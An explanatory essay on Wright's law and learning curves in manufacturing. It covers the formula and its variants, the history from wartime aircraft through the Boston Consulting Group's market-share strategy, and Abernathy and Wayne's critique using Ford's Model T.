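# Wright's law and the critiques of learning curves in manufacturing

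## What a learning curve measures

A learning curve relates the labor hours or money needed to make one unit of a product to the number of units already made. For many manufactured goods, unit cost falls as that number rises. Wright's law, which takes its name from Theodore Wright's 1936 paper on aircraft, is the hypothesis that unit cost drops by the same percentage each time cumulative output, the total made since the first unit, doubles. That total may be for one plant, one firm or a whole industry, so a curve is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which. Military buyers use learning curves to negotiate contracts, and governments use them to judge how much support a new energy technology needs. Some critics argue that the curve ends when the product changes, others that growth in annual output is the real cause of falling costs, and others that costs would have fallen with time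 anyway.

### The formula

In symbols, the law is

unit cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b, the learning exponent, sets how steeply cost falls. Jacobs, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves*, a textbook chapter, work through the standard example, an airplane whose first unit takes 100,000 labor hours. On what the trade calls an 80% curve, the second airplane takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. Each doubling multiplies the hours by 0.8, and that fixes the exponent: 2^(−b) has to equal 0.8, so b is about 0.32. The formula also covers the units in between. The third airplane takes 100,000 × 3^(−0.32), or roughly 70,200 hours.

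The progress ratio, 2^(−b), is the share of cost left after a doubling. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the share that disappears. An 80% curve therefore has a learning rate of 20%, and a 90% curve has a learning rate of only 10%. The difference compounds with each doubling. Jacobs and colleagues calculate that if the first unit costs $100, the thirtieth costs $59.63 on a 90% curve and $17.37 on a 70% curve.

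Learning-curve terminology is inconsistent and can confuse readers, although the underlying arithmetic is the same. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), an article for managers, gives 80% as the "rate of learning" in aircraft assembly, where most writers today would give 20%. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Unit Formulation*, calls the 80% figure the "slope" and writes the exponent as a negative number, −0.322. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) also uses a negative exponent, so its learning rate is written as 1 − 2^b.

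Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

log(unit cost) = log(a) − b × log(cumulative output)

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. A logarithmic axis spaces numbers by ratio, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 4 to 8 or from 500 to 1,000. With both axes drawn this way, every doubling of output is an equal step to the right and every 20% cut in cost an equal step down, and the points line up. On ordinary axes the same numbers plunge at first and then trail off. The straight line is much easier to extend into the future, which is a good part of its appeal. It also hides something. However long the production run, the last doubling on the chart contains half of all the units anyone has made.

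Each doubling of cumulative output takes more production than the last. The International Energy Agency (IEA) illustrates this with solar modules in *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000). Going from 1 to 2 megawatts of cumulative sales cut the price by 18%, but at 100 megawatts the industry had to sell another 100 to get the next 18%. A plant that makes 100 units a year doubles its cumulative output between the end of year 1 and the end of year 2, then again by the end of year 4, and again by the end of year 8. A constant percentage cost reduction per doubling is a constant percentage reduction per year only if cumulative output grows at a steady percentage.

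### Cost of the last unit, or average cost so far

"Unit cost" in the formula can be either the cost of the most recent unit (the unit form) or the average cost of all units up to that point (the cumulative-average form). Ahern and Ritschel (2025) attribute the average form to Wright and the unit form to a 1947 study by Crawford. The GAO notes in *Cumulative Average Formulation* that both forms use the same equation and differ only in how it is interpreted.

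The results differ a good deal. Suppose the average follows an 80% curve and the first airplane again takes 100,000 hours. The first two then average 80,000 hours, or 160,000 together, so the second took 60,000. The first four average 64,000 hours, or 256,000 together, which leaves 96,000 for the third and fourth combined. The table compares these results with those for the unit form, which come from Jacobs and colleagues.

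| Airplanes built | Unit form: hours for the latest | Unit form: average so far | Average form: average so far | Average form: hours for the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 | 78,553 | 64,000 | 45,369 |
| 8 | 51,200 | 66,824 | 51,200 | 35,457 |

Two estimators who both promise "an 80% curve" could thus bid about 535,000 and 410,000 hours for the same eight airplanes. Most of the difference is in the level of hours, not the rate of decline. After the early units, the latest airplane in the average form takes about 68% of the running average (1 − b), and its hours fall by the same 20% per doubling as in the unit form. Confusing the two forms therefore distorts a cost estimate more than an estimated learning rate. A plot of running averages can also look smooth even when production was uneven,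 because one bad month on the line barely moves an average taken over a thousand units.

### Hours, cost and price

A learning curve usually tracks labor hours or manufacturing cost for one standardized product. An experience curve tracks total cost or price, often for a whole product line or industry. Bruce Henderson, who founded the Boston Consulting Group, chose the name "experience curve" to distinguish it from the learning curve. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* he called the two "related, but quite different", because the learning curve covered only direct labor.

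A learning curve can be much shallower for total cost than for labor alone. In an invented example from Jacobs and colleagues, the Suboptimum Underwater Boat Company builds a miniature submarine for $500,000, of which $300,000 is labor and $200,000 materials. Labor follows a 70% curve, and materials cost the same every time. The second submarine costs $410,000, which is 82% of the first, and the fourth costs $347,000, about 85% of the second. The total-cost curve is not a power law, because the constant cost of materials makes up a growing share of the total. Comparing one factory's labor curve with another's total-cost curve is therefore a mistake, though an easy one to make when both have the same name and are given as percentages.

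Measuring cost in money also exposes the curve to inflation. *Profit from the Learning Curve* follows the construction cost of catalytic cracking units, which break heavy oil into lighter fuels, from 1942 to 1955. The cost followed an 80% curve in constant dollars but a 94% curve in the dollars refiners actually paid, so inflation hid most of the improvement. Montgomery and Day (1983), in *Diagnosing the Experience Curve*, therefore define the experience curve with inflation-adjusted cost and count only value added, meaning the cost a firm adds to the materials and parts it buys.

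Firms seldom publish their costs, so outsiders often plot prices instead. The IEA's curve for solar modules between 1976 and 1992 starts at $32 per watt, in 1992 dollars, for the first megawatt sold. Its exponent is 0.29, which corresponds to a progress ratio of 82%. The industry had sold 340 megawatts by 1992, and at that volume the formula gives $5.90 per watt, which matches the IEA's figure for that year.

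A price is a cost plus a margin, and margins change. Henderson described two patterns in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed* (1974). Prices of integrated circuits and crushed limestone ran parallel to cost, while prices of gas ranges and polyvinyl chloride stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped steeply. Henderson argued that the leading seller's costs kept falling while prices were flat, which widened its margin until competition forced the price down. A price curve for such a product would wrongly suggest that the factory learned almost nothing at first and then learned rapidly.

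### Learning and economies of scale

Economies of scale are reductions in unit cost that come from producing more per period, regardless of how much the firm produced before. Learning instead depends on the firm's cumulative output. *Productivity and the Learning Curve*, a chapter from an economics textbook, illustrates the difference with a firm that produces at the same rate every period. The firm gains nothing from scale, but its average cost still falls. In the opposite case, a large new plant has low costs from its first day because of its size. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, credit the economists Preston and Keachie with distinguishing in 1964 between a cost function that follows a firm's costs through time and one that gives the cost, at a single moment, of each level of output the firm might choose.

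Learning and economies of scale are different effects, but they can produce nearly the same numbers. *Profit from the Learning Curve* gives an engineers' rule of thumb that a plant with twice the capacity costs about 2^0.7, or 1.6, times as much to build. Each doubling of plant size therefore cuts construction cost per barrel of capacity to about 81% of its previous level, which is within a point or so of an 80% learning curve, without any learning. If an industry's plants double in size about as often as its cumulative output doubles, a chart of this cost against cumulative output will look like a learning curve even if scale accounts for the entire decline.

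### Fitting the line, and what a good fit is worth

Data points from real factories scatter around the line. In the aircraft data that *Profit from the Learning Curve* reproduces, they form a band with bumps where a model change or a move to a new building interrupted the work. Analysts find the line by regression, usually choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. They then report the fit, usually as R², the share of the variation in (log) cost that the line accounts for (94% for an R² of 0.94).

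A high R² means that cost and cumulative output moved together in a regular way, but it does not show that one caused the other to change. Clancy, who writes on the economics of innovation, asks readers to suppose that the cost of solar panels falls by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to how many have been made. If cumulative output also happens to double every two years, the data will fit an 80% curve exactly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) credits Sahal with first pointing out, in 1979, that Wright's law follows mathematically whenever cumulative output grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially.

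A regression that includes both cumulative output and the calendar year can estimate the effect of each with the other held fixed, but only if the two vary somewhat independently. In production data, explanatory variables often move so closely together that a regression cannot separate their effects, a problem statisticians call collinearity.

If an industry's annual output has grown by 25% a year for a long time, its cumulative output also grows by 25% a year and always equals five times the latest year's output. Both double about every 3.1 years. If cost falls by 20% over each of those periods, an analyst could report that it falls 20% per doubling of cumulative output, 20% per doubling of annual output, or about 7% a year. A regression cannot distinguish among these descriptions, because all three fit every year of the data perfectly.

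Actual series are never quite that smooth, so the software still returns estimates. Lafond and colleagues report that the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, become very large, and that the estimates change substantially when the analyst makes small changes to the equation. Collinearity leaves the estimates too imprecise to support a conclusion, but it does not push them in a particular direction.

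Even a sharp slump in production gives only limited help in separating the effect of cumulative output from that of time. If annual output in the example halves for a year, cumulative output still grows by 10%, instead of 25%. The slump makes it easier to distinguish the effects of annual and cumulative output, but cumulative output stays close to its trend over time because a running total smooths out fluctuations in annual output.

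### The question in dispute

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning behind these charts, which is that cumulative output measures experience, firms with more experience improve the technology, and the improvements lower cost. It reserves "experience curve" for the plot, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law. The distinction is helpful because the argument is mostly about what the plots mean, and hardly anyone doubts that many of them slope downward.

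Growth in cumulative output may cause cost to fall, or it may stand in for something else that grows along with it, such as research spending, better machinery or the size of plants. It may also merely occur during the same years in which progress elsewhere makes the product cheaper. Lafond and colleagues stress that the influence can also run the other way, because a lower cost allows a lower price, which increases sales and therefore cumulative output. A simple regression of cost on cumulative output mixes that effect in with any learning.

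Why costs fall as cumulative output grows may not matter much to a forecaster, so long as old trends continue. It matters a great deal to anyone who means to act on the curve, such as a firm that cuts its price to win volume or a government that subsidizes solar panels to make them cheaper. If cumulative output is the cause, extra production now brings the cost reduction forward. If it is a stand-in for the real cause, the result depends on whether extra production also increases that cause. If output and cost only happen to move together, the subsidy buys more solar panels but doesn't make them cheaper.

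## The case for cumulative output, from Wright's aircraft to market-share strategy

Promoters of the learning curve believed that making a product causes its cost to fall, and that a manager who knows the curve can plan on costs the factory has not reached yet. The idea grew out of discussions in American aviation in the 1920s about airplanes cheap enough for private owners. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, wanted to know how much building them in quantity would lower the cost. Mishina suggests in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of the plant that made Boeing's B-17 bomber, that Wright had the car industry in mind.

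### Wright's curve

Wright had little data. By his own account, he drew his first curve from two or three points and corrected it as more figures came in. Even after he had collected data for years, Mishina notes, one series in the 1936 paper covered fewer than 150 aircraft and the other fewer than 40.

Wright arrived at an 80% curve for labor, in the cumulative-average form. Material costs fell more slowly. Billon (1960), in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*, reports that Wright put raw material on a 95% curve and purchased parts on a somewhat steeper one, because more of their cost was labor. Less waste, more efficient cutting and cheaper purchasing all contributed to the savings on materials. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, adds that Wright assumed no major changes to the airplane during the run,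 and that his line for total cost changed slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th airplane. Later users tended to forget both details. At least two of the slope changes were beyond the range of his data, so a good part of the chart was extrapolation.

Wright gave four reasons for the decline. Workers become more proficient, and fewer changes interrupt them. The time spent setting up machines and fixtures is spread over more airplanes. And as the firm adds tools and standard procedures, it can use less skilled labor. Mishina points out how closely this follows Adam Smith, who in 1776 explained the output of a pin factory by the dexterity of its workers, the time they saved by not switching tasks, and the machines that helped them. Smith was explaining the advantages of scale, since a large market lets a factory divide up the work.

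Only one of Wright's reasons, the workers' growing proficiency, clearly depends on how many airplanes the plant has already built. Set-up time is spread over the airplanes in a batch, so the saving depends on batch size. A firm buys better tools when it expects a large order, and a plant with a firm order for 1,000 airplanes could buy them before it finished the first. Wright probably saw no need to choose between these explanations. Mishina observes that he always labeled the horizontal axis N, for the airplane's number in the production sequence, and was "quite possibly indifferent" to whether N stood for past output or for the scale of production. He may also have had no alternative, because airplanes took so long to build, and customers ordered so few, that output per month was hard to measure without counting fractions of an airplane. Wright may therefore not have held the view that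 later writers attached to his law.

Accounts also differ on whether Wright was first. W. B. Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* dates the discovery to 1925 and credits the commander of what is now Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Billon traced the story to two writers who name the officer as Leslie McDill, of McCook Field, the base's predecessor. One dates McDill's work to 1925 and the other to about 1932, and neither gives a source. Unlike Wright, McDill did not publish his findings. Wright stated in 1936 that he had started his studies in 1922, which is earlier than either date for McDill, but his own statement is the only evidence for it. Both men quite possibly noticed the same pattern in what was then a small industry.

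### War production and the doubts at RAND

The curve became a planning tool when President Roosevelt called for 50,000 airplanes a year. Planners had to decide how many workers and tools and how much floor space each factory needed to build bombers that then existed only in tiny numbers. The Army Air Forces made manufacturers report their production data. Billon writes that hundreds of plants were using the curve by the end of the war.

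The reports gave analysts far more data than Wright had. In 1947 Crawford and Strauss pooled 118 wartime aircraft models for the Air Force. According to dos Reis, in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, they found that the first unit took 14.3 labor hours per pound of airframe and that the progress ratio was 79.7%. At that rate, the thousandth airplane takes about 1.5 hours per pound. dos Reis thinks this study, more than any other, made 80% the standard figure in the industry. Searle, at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found a similar pattern in shipbuilding, where labor hours per ship fell by 10 to 26% each time a yard doubled its output.

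Middleton, also at the Bureau, concluded in 1945 that a 70% curve described the aircraft industry better than an 80% one. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured output differently. Crawford and Strauss followed each model from its own first unit, while Middleton added up all the pounds of airframe a plant had produced, whatever the model.

RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, took up the question in 1948, when it needed cost estimates for competing weapon systems. Alchian (1963), in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, recalls that the airframe records revealed a "potentially embarrassing error". Estimators had related cost to the rate of output and ignored the number of units produced. Economists made few more direct cases for cumulative output, though Alchian called quantity "another relevant variable" and did not propose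 dropping the rate of output. He finished the paper by 1949, but because it relied on classified data, it was not published until 1963, when economists were already building the idea into formal theory.

Alchian studied records from 22 airframe plants and found no point at which hours stopped falling, which supported the curve. He added that they might stop at outputs larger than his data covered. But no single curve fit every airplane, because both the starting level and the slope differed from model to model, even among bombers or among fighters.

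He then tested the curves as forecasts. Colasuonno reports that an average curve, for the whole industry or for one type of aircraft, missed the labor hours for the first 1,000 airplanes by 25% on average. Fitting the curve to the manufacturer's own past performance reduced the error only to 22%.

Whether an error of 22% is acceptable depends on the alternative. On an 80% curve, the first 1,000 airplanes take, on average, about 16% as many hours as the first. A planner who budgeted every airplane at the cost of the first would overshoot roughly sixfold. The curve is much more accurate than that, and may be good enough for deciding how many factories to convert. It isn't good enough for a fixed-price contract, because a 22% error can easily exceed the contractor's whole profit. It is also worrying that a firm's own record helped so little. If past output drove cost in a stable way, a plant's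 history should have predicted its future much better than an industry average.

### Asher's case against the straight line

In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, another RAND study, Asher (1956) questioned whether the learning curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. His main argument doesn't depend on data. If the jobs in building an airframe follow straight lines with different slopes, the curve for their total cost bends toward the flattest slope, because the costs that fall slowest come to dominate the total, as in the submarine example.

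The economist Werner Hirsch, studying a maker of machine tools in the early 1950s, found average progress ratios of about 87% for machining and 75% for assembly. If those ratios applied to an airframe whose first unit needed 100,000 hours, three-quarters of it assembly and the rest machining, the second unit would take 78,000 hours, and production would appear to follow a 78% curve. By unit 2,048, eleven doublings from the start, machining would account for 63% of the hours, and the latest doubling would have cut the total by only 18%. That unit would take about 8,600 hours, compared with a forecast of about 6,500 from extending the original 78% curve.

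Asher's real data behaved in much the same way. According to Colasuonno, a straight line drawn from unit 100 to unit 1,000 could be wrong by more than 25% at the end, while one drawn from unit 600 to unit 1,000 had a negligible error. Materials added to the bend because their cost fell much more slowly than the cost of labor, so their share of production cost rose from about 10% for the first unit to almost 40% for the thousandth. Colasuonno has a fair reply to the purely mathematical part of the argument. Real points scatter, every fitted line is an approximation, and the sum of several scattered series may still lie close enough to a straight line for practical use. Asher himself accepted short projections, and longer ones where the user could tolerate a large error.

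Asher also suggested that so many wartime curves had looked straight because aircraft makers were moving from small lots to mass production, and better methods kept arriving throughout the war. Each improvement lowered the level toward which cost was falling, so the curve did not flatten. If he was right, cumulative output partly measured an industry's progress through a one-time change. A mature industry on the same curve would have no such series of improvements ahead of it.

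Asher, however, considered the rate of output to be of minor importance within a certain range and "definitely subordinate to the effect of cumulative production", because hours per airplane generally kept falling after a plant had reached its peak rate. Hirsch had likewise found little relation between labor hours and the scale of production in machine tools, perhaps because machining and assembly required fixed combinations of workers and equipment.

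British records seem to show the opposite. Billon describes two factories that built the same aircraft with similar equipment, one at about 15 a week and the other at 55, and the faster factory used half the hours per aircraft. Eric Mensforth, who reported the case in 1947, credited the larger volume, which allowed more specialization. But the faster factory would also soon have built more aircraft in total, so the comparison cannot separate scale from experience.

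### A law for every industry

Scheduling can't be the whole explanation for the aircraft curve, although plants may simply use the hours they are allowed if the military schedules labor along an 80% line. Billon studied 54 products from three manufacturers that did not plan with a learning curve. Hours fell regularly in most cases, and in fifty of them the correlation with the fitted line was above 0.90. But the slopes varied so much, even among models of one type of product, that nobody could choose the right one before production began. Forecasters usually needed figures from three to five production lots first.

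Hirschmann went much further in 1964, calling the curve "an underlying natural characteristic of organized activity". He argued that people learn and machines don't, so the slope depends on how much of the direct labor is assembly rather than machine work. He expected an 80% curve where assembly makes up three-quarters of the labor, as in airframes, about 85% where it makes up half, and about 90% where it makes up a quarter.

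Oil refining was Hirschmann's hardest case, since a refinery is mostly equipment and has few workers, but he found improvement there too. In 1951 the world's fluid catalytic cracking units were processing about a third more oil than their designers had intended. When Hirschmann plotted the time one unit needed to process 100,000 barrels against its cumulative throughput, the points followed roughly a 90% curve. Units improve because designers build safety margins into critical equipment and operators learn to use them. Engineers then remove the remaining bottlenecks, and progress slows because the easy ones are removed first.

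Hirschmann thought disbelief in further progress was one of the main things that stopped it, and he called this "ceiling psychology". In one of his examples, a subcontractor expected its costs to fall for a while and then level off, which they did. The aircraft company it supplied insisted that costs could fall further and sent a team to show how. Costs then resumed their decline along the curve the aircraft company had predicted. In another plant, a new machine reached its rated capacity with difficulty after about four weeks. The engineers were about to leave it alone when a consultant noticed that its output was still following a learning curve. They kept working on it, and in four months the machine was producing three times its rating.

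These stories are good evidence that managers often stop too early. They are weaker evidence for cumulative output, and arguably count against it. The subcontractor kept producing while its costs stood still, so production alone was not enough. A team with better methods restarted the decline. Hirschmann conceded as much when he wrote that progress must be "continuously, vigorously, and resourcefully sought". He also counted research, new equipment and better-educated workers as parts of industrial learning, and he read even the falling price of Ford's Model T as a learning curve. With a definition that broad, almost any fall in cost counts as learning, and any failure to fall can be blamed on a lack of effort.

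There was also contrary evidence by then. Nicholas Baloff studied the start of production in machine-intensive plants and found that in 20 of 28 cases productivity rose for a time and then levelled off. Colasuonno offers a plausible explanation in which the plateau is real and results from sensible management of engineers' scarce time. Early on, a doubling of output may take weeks, so a team assigned to the process quickly justifies its cost. Later the same percentage gain takes years, so management moves the team to a newer product.

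### Arrow's learning by doing

Kenneth Arrow gave the idea its best-known theoretical form in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He used the airframe evidence to argue that production itself raises productivity, whereas most growth theory at the time treated technical progress as a function of time. Arrow had already studied airframe costs at RAND, where Arrow and Arrow (1950), in *Methodology Problems in Airframe Cost-Performance Studies*, looked for ways to predict an airframe's cost from its performance.

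Arrow, however, measured experience by cumulative investment rather than cumulative output. He reasoned that repeating the same task teaches people less and less, so steady learning requires new problems, and that each new machine changes the conditions in which people work. He also assumed that later investors learn from a firm's investment without paying the firm for it. Private firms therefore invest less than would be best for the economy as a whole. His reasoning is an argument for public support of investment, but learning that spreads this way gives no single firm a lasting advantage over its rivals.

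### From labor hours to market share

The Boston Consulting Group drew nearly the opposite lesson. Henderson traces its version to a client in a process industry that had cut its costs for years and was still only a marginal competitor. Profitability in that industry closely tracked market share, and Henderson's explanation was that the client was following larger competitors down a cost curve without ever catching up. A later study of television parts fitted the same idea. The costs of color and black-and-white parts were falling at strikingly different rates, although the same workers made both in the same factory with the same processes.

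In 1966 the consultants compared semiconductor prices from the Electronic Industries Association with the industry's accumulated volume. For some products, the inflation-adjusted price had fallen by about 25% with every doubling of volume. The firm's usual rule became that the inflation-adjusted cost of value added falls by 20 to 30% each time accumulated experience doubles. Henderson maintained that one could measure the effect in "any business, any industry, any cost element, anywhere".

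The new curve went far beyond Wright's labor curve for one model of aircraft, and much of the evidence for it consisted of prices. It was also surprisingly steep, since Henderson put the decline in labor hours at only 10 to 15% per doubling. If total cost falls faster than labor hours, something other than practice on the factory floor must account for much of the difference. One possible cause is capital investment. Henderson observed that firms moving down the curve typically replace labor with capital, and that costs do not fall as expected when a company limits its investment by demanding a high return.

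The strategic argument links market share to cumulative output. A firm with twice its rival's market share sells twice as many units each year, and if the shares hold for long enough, it will also have made about twice as many in total. If costs fall 25% with each doubling of cumulative output, its costs are then 25% lower than the rival's, and a firm with four times the rival's share has costs 44% lower. At any price on which the smaller firm just breaks even, the leader earns a large margin, which it can spend on keeping its lead. Market share is therefore worth buying, and it is best bought early, when cumulative output is small and a modest number of sales is enough to double it.

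A firm buys market share by pricing below its current costs, based on the lower costs it expects to reach. Suppose two firms have each made 100 units of a new product at a current unit cost of $100, and each firm's unit cost falls 25% with every doubling of its cumulative output. One firm cuts its price to $80. Its rival follows, but the first firm wins 300 of the next 400 sales because it moved first.

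The price-cutter loses about $600 in total on roughly its first 70 sales. By then its cost has dropped below $80, and it finishes the 300 units about $2,600 ahead. It has now made 400 units, and its cost is about $56. The rival has made 200, has lost about $550 over the same period, and has a cost of $75. The price-cutter can now charge $75, which leaves its rival no profit, and earn nearly $19 a unit. On Henderson's reasoning, the seemingly safer choice of charging $100 at the start would attract competitors and let them gain experience of their own.

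Market growth was central to the strategy. Cumulative output doubles every few years in a fast-growing market, but takes about 23 years to double in one that has long grown by only 3% a year. A firm in a fast-growing market can also gain share by winning new customers, without taking any from its rivals. The advice was therefore to fight for share in young, growing markets and draw cash from mature ones.

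### What the chain assumes

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how the rival responds. If the second firm matches the price cut immediately and the two split the next 400 sales evenly, each will have made 300 units and reached a unit cost of about $63. Neither will have an advantage, and most of the benefit of lower cost will have gone to customers. This outcome is fairly likely when every firm in an industry has read the same advice.

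The chain also requires each firm to keep what it learns. In the earlier case, the price-cutter has made 400 units and its rival 200. If engineers change jobs, suppliers sell the same improved machines to everyone, and each firm takes the other's product apart, both firms learn from the industry's total output. That total has risen from 200 units to 600, so both have a cost of about $63, whatever their market shares. The price-cutter has paid for experience that its rival gets free. Later studies of chip makers found that firms learn from one another's production, though less than from their own.

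This makes the semiconductor evidence less useful than it looked. A chart of industry prices against industry volume shows that prices fall as volume accumulates, but it would look the same whether firms learned only from their own output or from everyone's. The strategy pays only if firms learn mainly from their own. Henderson did have some data on individual firms. One chart plots General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers separately, each against its own cumulative output, using confidential data that antitrust litigation had made public. But data from three makers of heavy electrical equipment is limited evidence for a rule about every industry.

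Even the correlation between profit and market share that Henderson started from may reflect reverse causality. A firm with a better process or site may charge less and so win customers. A competitor that gained the same share by cutting prices would not gain the better process.

The advantage of experience also depends on the curve's slope. On the 90% curve that Hirschmann expected in machine-paced work, a firm with twice its rival's experience has costs only 10% lower. A newcomer with a modern plant might eliminate that advantage on its first day. Henderson admitted that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism behind the curve, and said the same was true of gravitation. He also wrote that the absence of the effect was "almost a warning of mismanagement". Like Hirschmann's appeal to effort, this keeps a business that doesn't follow the rule from counting as evidence against it.

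The doctrine lost much of its standing around 1980. Growth in many industries had slowed during the 1970s, so cumulative output doubled less often and market share was harder to gain without strong resistance from competitors. Texas Instruments, perhaps the best-known company to price this way, gave up digital watches in 1981 and home computers in 1983, after severe price competition in both. In October 1981 *Fortune* published Walter Kiechel's article *The Decline of the Experience Curve*.

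Academics grew more skeptical at about the same time. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2024) quotes a 1984 review by Dutton that warned against simplistic use of an industry's curve or even a firm's own. "Predicting future progress rates from past historical patterns has proved unreliable," Dutton wrote, 35 years after Alchian had reached much the same result with the wartime airframes.

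## Abernathy and Wayne: product change ends the curve

In 1974, Bruce Henderson circulated a pamphlet titled *Why Costs Go Down Forever*, as Ghemawat recounts in *Competition and Business Strategy in Historical Perspective*. William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne were much more pessimistic about where the curve leads in *Limits of the Learning Curve*, published the same year in the *Harvard Business Review*. They accepted the curve's shape and thought a firm that keeps making one product can go on finding savings for a very long time, but that its customers will eventually want a different product, often because a competitor has offered one. Demand for product change therefore sets the practical limit to cost reduction, and a firm usually reaches that limit before it runs out of savings to find.

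Abernathy and Wayne also argued that cutting costs makes the eventual change harder. A firm that pursues low cost intensively ends up with "a reduced ability to make innovative changes" and so is less able to respond to a competitor's. The danger of misjudging the limit grows with the firm's success. If they were right, the Boston Consulting Group's advice to buy market share early left out this loss of ability to innovate.

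Success raises the risk partly because firms tend to take the best savings first. Suppose a $10,000 machine that works only on the current model saves $5,000 a year. It pays for itself in two years, so the firm hardly needs to know how long the model will last. Once the firm has bought all the machines like that, the next $10,000 machine may save only $1,000 a year, and the firm will recover its money only if the model lasts another ten years. A manager who watches only costs also gets no warning that customers are losing interest.

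### The Model T on an 85% curve

Abernathy and Wayne's main case is Ford, which introduced the Model T in the fall of 1908 and had built about 15 million by 1927. They traced the car's price, in 1958 dollars, along an 85% curve from about $3,000 to under $900. A fall of that size takes about 7.4 doublings of cumulative output, or a 170-fold increase. Counting from the 10,660 cars of the first model year, Ford would have needed to build about 1.8 million, a total it passed in 1917.

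A few years earlier, Ford had been a flexible shop in which craftsmen worked with general-purpose tools, according to Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. Between 1905 and 1909 it developed, produced and sold five different engines, with two to six cylinders. Then the company settled on one car. It bought or built dozens of machines that could do only one job on that car, including one that painted wheels automatically, according to Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T*.

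Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2025), in *The Model T*, report that assembling a chassis took 12.5 hours of labor in the summer of 1913 and 2 hours and 38 minutes that December, after Ford had installed a moving assembly line. In 1914 Ford made 260,722 cars with 13,000 employees, or about 20 per employee, while all other American car companies together made a little over 4 per employee. This comparison somewhat overstates Ford's productivity advantage, because most of the others made larger and more elaborate cars.

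The assembly line also shows how loosely the curve can fit individual changes in production. Ford's cumulative output grew by perhaps a quarter in those few months of 1913, but on an 85% curve, a 79% fall in hours would require cumulative output to double more than nine times. Chassis assembly was one operation among many, so the price of the whole car could still follow a fairly smooth line despite a drop this large.

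### Six kinds of change inside the firm

Abernathy and Wayne used six categories to describe what happens to a firm as it moves down the learning curve. The table lists them alongside what happened at Ford.

| Category | Direction of change as cost falls | At Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Fewer models, fewer changes | One model, sold only in black from 1914 to 1925 |
| Equipment and process technology | More capital, more of it specialized | Plant and equipment per dollar of sales rose from 11 cents (1913) to nearly 33 cents (1926) |
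| Tasks and flow of work | Finer division of labor, less time in process | Throughput time fell from 21 days to 4 |
| Scale | Large central plants for parts, scattered plants for assembly | Highland Park and then River Rouge supplied branch assembly plants |
| Materials | Closer control of supply, often through ownership | The Rouge made its own steel and glass |
| Labor | Operatives replace craftsmen | Semiskilled workers tended the line; salaried staff fell from nearly 5% of employees to under 2% |

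Each of these changes makes sense because it lowers the cost of the existing car, but most of them also make a different car more expensive to introduce. Utterback, who developed the idea further with Abernathy, stresses that the categories have to change together. A new engine block needs a new machine to bore it, and may also need a different grade of iron from the foundry and different jobs along the line. A skilled machinist in a shop with general-purpose tools can handle much of that, but in a plant where every machine depends on the one before it, even a small change can affect much of the plant.

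As a rough measure of Ford's exposure, scrapping all its plant and equipment would have cost the equivalent of about six weeks' sales in 1913 and nearly four months' sales in 1926. Profit margins offered less and less protection, since manufacturing cost had reached 93% of the list price on some models. The dealer's share also came out of the list price, so Ford sold those models for less than they cost to make whenever the dealer kept more than 7%.

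Two of these measures probably overstate how rigid Ford had become. A steel mill can supply any car, so new investment in making materials did not tie Ford to the Model T as a wheel-painting machine did. Repeated price cuts also shrank the sales dollars in the denominator. Salaried staff fell from 5% to 2% of employees, but if the workforce grew two and a half times over the same period, Ford employed as many salaried people at the end as at the start.

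Abernathy and Wayne listed Ford's innovations and had four experts rate the importance of each, so that a small refinement would not count as much as a new engine. They then compared the ratings with the history of Ford's models. Product innovation was strong in the years before the Model T and weak during its long run, when the important advances were mostly in the factory. It picked up again when Ford needed to replace the Model T.

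The ratings rest on hindsight and come from only four raters, but they agree with Utterback's account, in which the Model T received incremental changes for 15 years and no fundamental ones. The direction of causation is less clear. Ford fixed the design so that it could build special machines for it, which makes the lack of product innovation at least as much a condition of the cheap car as a consequence. The ratings also can't show whether Ford changed its product little because it had lost the ability to innovate or because it chose not to.

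### The changeover of 1927

The changeover to the Model A is better evidence of whether Ford could change, because by then it wanted to. In 1921 Ford had about 60% of the American market for cars and trucks, and General Motors' Chevrolet had about 4%. Alfred Sloan, who became president of General Motors in 1923, later wrote that competing with Ford head-on would have been "suicidal". General Motors instead offered a better-equipped car at a somewhat higher price.

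Buyers also increasingly wanted closed cars. By Sloan's figures, these grew from about a tenth of the market in 1919 to 85% in 1927. The Model T's light chassis suited an open car, but a closed body was heavy, and Ford could not fix that by making the same chassis more cheaply. *Tin Lizzie's Last Stand*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, describes a round of improvements to the last Model Ts, forced largely by competitors who promised more style and features. Customers liked the improvements, but sales did not recover much.

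Ford stopped producing the Model T at the end of May 1927. According to Abernathy and Wayne, the company lost $200 million in the changeover, replaced 15,000 machine tools and laid off 60,000 workers in Detroit. Ford sold fewer than 500,000 cars that year, less than half as many as Chevrolet, according to HISTORY.com's *Last day of Model T production at Ford* (2010). Few of the old machines had any further use. The Henry Ford (2020), a museum in Dearborn, Michigan, displays a milling machine that it describes as the only survivor of the custom-designed, high-production tools from Highland Park.

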